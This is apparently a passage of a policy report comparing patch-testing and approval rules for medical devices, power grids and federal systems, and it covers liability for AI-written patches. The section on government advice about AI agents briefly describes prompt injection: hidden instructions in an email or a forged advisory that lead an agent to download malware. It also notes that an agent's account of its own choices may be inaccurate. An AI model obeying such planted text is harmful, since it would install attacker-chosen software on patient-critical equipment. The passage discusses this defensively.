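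By the 3/n rule, a clinic would need about 100,000 trouble-free updates to show that complete failures occurred in no more than 0.003% of updates. No hospital has that many pacemaker patients, so a clinic could not have relied on a small first group to reveal the danger. It had to rely on temporary pacing equipment in the room to protect its patients.

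## What present rules require before a patch is installed

The FDA does not have to approve every security patch, though many people in health care believe it does. It approved the St. Jude pacemaker update before clinics installed it, but for most patches, the manufacturer decides when the testing is good enough, and no regulator sees the patch before a hospital installs it. Rules for power grids and other critical systems also leave most of the decision to the companies involved.

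The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Deadline | Testing before installation | Who approves | Automatic installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law (section 524B and FDA quality rules) | Device manufacturers | A regular cycle; as soon as possible for critical flaws | Manufacturer validates each change | Manufacturer; the FDA for some changes | No rule |
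| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device manufacturers | None for patches | Manufacturer validates | Manufacturer; a certification body for some changes | No rule |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | None in force; 15 or 30 days proposed | None specified | The hospital | No rule |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Suppliers and users of health IT | None | Clinical risk assessment | Clinical safety officer and senior managers | No rule |
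| CIP-007 and CIP-010 (North America) | Operators of major grid systems | 35 days to assess, then 35 to patch or write a plan | Required for the highest-impact systems | Whoever the company authorises | No rule |
| IEC 62443-2-3 | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | None fixed | By the supplier, then the operator | Both | Left to the operator |
| NIST control SI-2 | US federal agencies | Each agency sets its own | Required, with exceptions | The agency | Optional |
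| EU Regulation 2024/2690 | Cloud, data-centre and some other digital companies | "A reasonable time" | Required | The company | No rule |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Manufacturers of connected products, except medical devices | "Without delay" | Regular security tests of the product | Manufacturer; users can opt out | On by default, with exceptions for professional networks |

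### When the FDA reviews a patch

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port counts as able to connect. A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for handling flaws found after sale and a list of the device's software components. It must also offer patches on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", or as soon as possible when a critical flaw could put patients at unacceptable risk.

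The section does not require the FDA to approve those patches. Whether a patch needs review depends mainly on how it changes the device. Most patches only strengthen security and typically need no review. The FDA may want to review a patch that changes how a device encrypts data or checks who is giving it commands, or one that adds a new way to connect or receive updates. The pacemaker update was this kind of patch, because it made the pacemaker check that any equipment trying to communicate with it was authorised. A switch to a different operating system may also need review, because it could affect much more than security.

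These criteria could discourage manufacturers from adding automated patching to old equipment. A company that gives a ten-year-old pump a better way to receive updates may need a new FDA review, which would also bring the pump under section 524B.

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers flaws in devices already on sale. The manufacturer estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly patients could be hurt, then must classify the risk as controlled (acceptably low) or uncontrolled. If the risk is controlled, the fix is a routine patch, and the manufacturer generally doesn't have to report it as a correction. A flaw that only exposes patient records normally falls into this group, because the FDA does not count a loss of privacy as patient harm under this guidance.

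A manufacturer must report an uncontrolled risk to the FDA. However, the agency does not intend to enforce this if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies any interim protection and plans a fix.
- Within 60 days, it validates the fix and distributes it.
- It takes an active part in an organisation that shares information about threats to medical devices.

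The 60 days are therefore a condition for avoiding a report, although people sometimes describe them as a legal deadline for patching. The guidance also allows a manufacturer to block an attack before supplying a patch. In one example, a manufacturer with no patch ready tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks, then supplies a patch by day 60.

The manufacturer's 60 days end when the fix reaches customers, and the FDA sets no deadline for hospitals to install it. Critical updates to hospital equipment take an average of 491 days to apply, according to Siemens Healthineers figures reported by DAIC. If that is right, halving the 60 days would remove only a small part of the delay.

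### What the manufacturer must prove, and what a hospital may change

The manufacturer must validate every patch, including those the FDA never sees. In this report's terms, it must show that the patch is effective and harmless. The FDA says this means confirming that the patch fixes the flaw "without unintentionally creating exposure to other risks". Since February 2026, the legal basis has been ISO 13485, an international quality standard that the FDA has incorporated into its rules. The standard requires validation to follow a documented plan and show that the product meets the requirements for its intended use.

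Neither the standard nor the guidance specifies how many devices a manufacturer must test or for how long. A manufacturer could reasonably test a new password screen for a day and a change to a pump's motor control for a month. So a hospital that knows only that the manufacturer validated a patch can't tell how much testing the patch had. It would have to ask which device versions the manufacturer tested, for how long and with what other equipment attached.

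An FDA fact sheet treats the idea that hospitals can't patch medical devices as a myth. The agency says hospitals "may need to patch or change devices" or the networks around them, and recommends that they assess the risk and work closely with the manufacturer. This is more permissive than ECRI's advice to leave every device alone until the manufacturer gives specific instructions.

In practice, a hospital has the most freedom outside the device, where it can change a firewall rule or move a scanner to a separate network. Installing the manufacturer's own patch is also ordinary maintenance. But anyone who rewrites the device's software may take on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

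### The position in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to develop software in line with the state of the art, including information security, verification and validation. They must also state what network and security protections the device needs. The regulation sets no schedule for patches.

For most devices above the lowest risk level, a notified body checks the manufacturer's work. This is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national government has authorised to certify devices. Depending on the type of device, the notified body may have to approve changes that could affect safety or performance, but an ordinary security patch usually would not need this approval. EU guidance on older devices lists security updates among the changes that are not normally significant. If a patch is meant to prevent serious harm, the manufacturer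 must notify national authorities, normally before it begins the correction, but it can act first in an emergency.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, but *From QMSR to the EU CRA*, an article by MedCrypt, which sells device security products, explains that the act generally covers companion apps and update servers. A pump and the server that updates it can therefore be subject to different rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products under the act have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

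From then, the act will require products to install security updates automatically by default, where appropriate, and let users postpone updates or opt out. This is the strongest support for automatic patching among these rules. But the act's preamble exempts products for professional networks where users would not expect automatic updates, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. A home router would normally update itself, while a controller in a water plant probably would not have to.

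The act also requires manufacturers to release security fixes separately from new features where they can. That should help people who want to test every patch, since smaller patches contain less to check.

EU Regulation 2024/2690 is more specific about testing. It applies the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law to companies such as cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers. These companies must test security patches before applying them to live systems, get them from trusted sources and check that nobody has altered them. They may decline a patch if its disadvantages outweigh its security benefits, but must document their reasons. If an emergency prevents them from following their normal procedure for changes, they must record the result of the change and explain why they could not follow the procedure.

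NIS2 applies to hospitals and power companies through national laws, but this regulation's detailed patching rules do not. A hospital that rents its records system from a cloud provider may benefit indirectly, because the provider has to test patches on its own systems. However, the provider may know nothing about the bedside monitors that send readings to those records.

### The US deadlines that never took effect

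The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic patient records in the US. It requires hospitals to assess and reduce risks, but it sets no deadline for patching. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed deadlines of 15 calendar days to patch a critical risk and 30 to patch a high one. The period would start when the hospital identified the need for the patch, or when the patch was released if that was later.

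These deadlines are not binding, though some compliance guides already present them that way. The department has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm takes the new date as a sign that the department has not given up on the rule. On 4 November, *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), by the EHR Association, which represents suppliers of electronic health records, still gave July 2027 as the earliest date. A separate HIPAA rule, which came up for congressional review in December, changes the Privacy Rule, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* shows.

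The proposal would let a hospital miss a deadline if the only available patch would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of patient records. The hospital would have to document the problem and protect the system another way. The exception might not cover a patch that left the records intact but made an infusion pump unreliable. If the department revives the rule, it could close this gap by adding patient safety to the exception.

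Other parts of the proposal might help more than the deadlines. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network, and scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). A hospital with incomplete records, like those in Kustosch's study, could miss a 15-day deadline without knowing it applied.

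MedCrypt reports that Texas has issued guidance that hospitals should assess the security of their medical devices against the FDA's recommendations. A Senate committee has also approved a bill on health care cybersecurity.

### England's clinical safety standards

England has two mandatory standards on the risks that health IT can pose to patients. DCB0129 applies to suppliers, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. They also require a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient and what staff have done about each one.

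Both standards apply to later changes as well as to the original system. When a supplier patches an electronic prescribing program, for example, the supplier's safety officer might consider whether the patch could hide a drug allergy or show an old dose. The hospital then has to consider its own risks, such as whether doctors could still prescribe if the program failed overnight. Each assessment may be short for a small patch.

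Of the rules in the table, these come closest to requiring the clinical hazard review that supporters of testing want. But they set no deadline and include no method for weighing the risk of a patch against the risk of waiting. A hospital could deal with this by entering the unpatched flaw in the same log. The safety officer would then see both dangers together and have to justify a delay as carefully as an installation.

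### Power grids, factories and federal agencies

North America's grid reliability standards have the most precise timetable. Under CIP-007, operators of high- and medium-impact systems, such as large control centres and major substations, must assess newly released security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install the patches that apply to them or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. An operator could therefore leave a patch uninstalled for 70 days, or longer under a plan, and still comply. The operator sets the plan's timetable, but a senior manager or delegate must approve any extension.

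CIP-010 requires operators to authorise and record the change a patch makes, and to check that the software is authentic if the supplier provides a way to do so. Before the change, they must identify which security controls it might affect, and afterwards they must confirm that those controls still work. For the highest-impact systems, they must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible, either on a test system or, with care, on the live one.

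The test required by CIP-010 has to show that security controls such as access restrictions and logging still work, but not that the control room still displays the right voltage. Grid operators have strong reasons to test for that anyway, but a patch could meet the requirement and still disrupt the control of electricity.

Factories and other industrial sites often use IEC 62443-2-3, a 2015 technical report on patching control systems. The supplier tests whether a patch from a company such as Microsoft works with its control software, and labels the patch approved or not approved. The operator then tests it on site and decides whether to authorise installation. The report also defines a file format for the supplier's results, so that an operator's software can read them automatically. Hospitals could use a similar format to share results from testing patches for the same scanner.

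US federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue of security controls, which covers patching under SI-2. Agencies must test updates "for effectiveness and potential side effects before installation" and install them within a period that each agency chooses, though Directive 26-04 now limits that choice for civilian agencies. Automatic installation is optional, as is removing old versions of the software after an update. Removing them stops an attacker from reactivating a vulnerable version, but it may also leave staff with nothing to roll back to.

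In its explanation of SI-2, NIST accepts that testing may be unnecessary or impractical for some updates, such as simple malware signatures. The McAfee file that disabled hospital computers in 2010 was an update of this kind, so a hospital would be safer following NIST's stricter advice for industrial equipment.

In August 2025, after a presidential order on cybersecurity, NIST added controls intended to make updates safer. One would require an organisation that adopted it to find out why an update failed and plan a correction, instead of just trying again. The others cover a consistent format for security logs and the design of systems that can keep working or recover when something goes wrong.

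### What governments advise about AI agents

Most of these rules do not distinguish between a person who approves a patch and a program that does. Official advice on AI agents is more direct but not binding.

The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the US and their Five Eyes intelligence partners published general guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents as systems that can plan and act without human intervention. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance recommends human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also advises organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

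This advice could require a patching agent to get approval even for a routine patch, if "system resets" includes the restart that many patches require. The consequences of an error depend on the machine, so a hospital would still need something like the gate table to apply the advice.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using agents for cyber defence. It recommends requiring human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", giving agents only the permissions they need for their task, and starting with lower-risk uses. Organisations should give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards develop, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Deciding how much confidence is enough is difficult, since a year of successful laptop patches, for example, would be weak evidence that an agent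 could safely patch ventilators.

The May guidance also warns that attackers can hide instructions in material that an agent reads. In its example, a phishing email causes an agent that monitors email to download malware. A patching agent reads security warnings, bug reports and suppliers' notes, any of which an attacker might try to forge. Human approval would help only if the approver checked where the patch came from and did not rely on the agent's summary.

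For industrial equipment, the main document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries. It covers AI agents and tells operators to set up human oversight and ways for systems to fail safely. It also warns that AI can distract operators with false alarms, and that staff who rely on it may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. That matters on night shifts, when a hospital might want to leave more decisions to a machine but has the fewest people who could take over.

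The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI safety components in power and water supply. But its preamble excludes components whose only purpose is cybersecurity. An agent that only patches security flaws may therefore be exempt, even if a bad patch could stop a pump.

### Who answers for a patch the manufacturer did not write

A manufacturer's responsibility is fairly clear when it adopts a machine-written patch. According to the FDA fact sheet, a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software in a device is responsible for the device's security and safe performance. So if a scanner company includes a fix to an open-source imaging toolkit in an update, it has to validate the fix, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

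Responsibility is much less clear when the manufacturer has not accepted the patch. Suppose a hospital hires a security company whose AI system rewrites part of an infusion pump's software, and the pump later gives a patient the wrong dose. The hospital, the security company, the AI developer and the pump's manufacturer might share the blame.

Under US device law, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has many of the original manufacturer's duties. Under FDA guidance from 2024, installing the manufacturer's own updates is not normally remanufacturing, but many other software changes are likely to be. The security company in this example would therefore take a serious legal risk, and so might the hospital if it made the change itself. A patch that only closed the flaw might not count as a significant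 change, but whoever installed it would need evidence that it did nothing else.

In many US states, a manufacturer sued over a patient's injury can defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered its product after the sale. The patient would then probably sue the hospital and the security company. But a hospital could also be sued if it left a known flaw unpatched and an attacker used that flaw to harm a patient. No rule in the table gives legal protection to a hospital that weighs these risks carefully.

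EU law is more explicit. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make its developer liable for defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The original manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. Courts have not yet decided how this applies when an outsider writes the missing update.

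The safest course is to share the patch with the manufacturer, as the team that fixed the Contec patient monitor did, and persuade it to validate and adopt the change. This doesn't work if the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports the device. The hospital must then choose between modifying the device at its own legal risk, protecting it with network controls, and replacing it. Network controls will often be the easiest to justify because they leave the device as the manufacturer validated it.

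### What evidence a regulator might accept

Neither the FDA nor the EU has published a separate test standard for machine-written patches to medical devices. The ordinary validation duty applies, and the FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation gives some idea of what that involves. After a change, the manufacturer should examine the effect on the whole program as well as on the lines that changed. For a machine-written patch to a pump, a reasonable file of evidence might include:

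- the attack working before the patch and failing afterwards, along with variations that the AI system did not see while writing the patch;
- tests of doses, alarms and data links on a real pump, with the exact model and software version;
- an assessment of what could happen to a patient if the patch failed;
- a review by someone who did not write the patch or run the system that wrote it;
- a record of who approved installation and how staff would reverse it.

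This list is only an example, and a regulator might want more. The approval record could be the hardest part for an autonomous system. CISA warns that a reliable audit trail of an AI system's decisions may be difficult to produce, even where the law requires one. A log can record what the agent did and which tests it ran, but the agent's own explanation of why it chose a patch may not be accurate.

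Regulators would also have to decide how specific to be. The EHR Association objects that parts of the HIPAA proposal would require hospitals to follow "authoritative sources" without naming any. A rule that required "adequate evidence" about a machine-written patch would similarly leave manufacturers unsure what to provide. Naming a particular AI benchmark would be clearer, but advances in AI might make the benchmark obsolete before the rule took effect.

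An existing FDA procedure could offer a way around this. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test them and what results the tests must show. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA has published guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, but a manufacturer could propose something similar for security patches that would otherwise need review. The FDA would then review the testing method once, and the manufacturer would still have to show that each patch passed.
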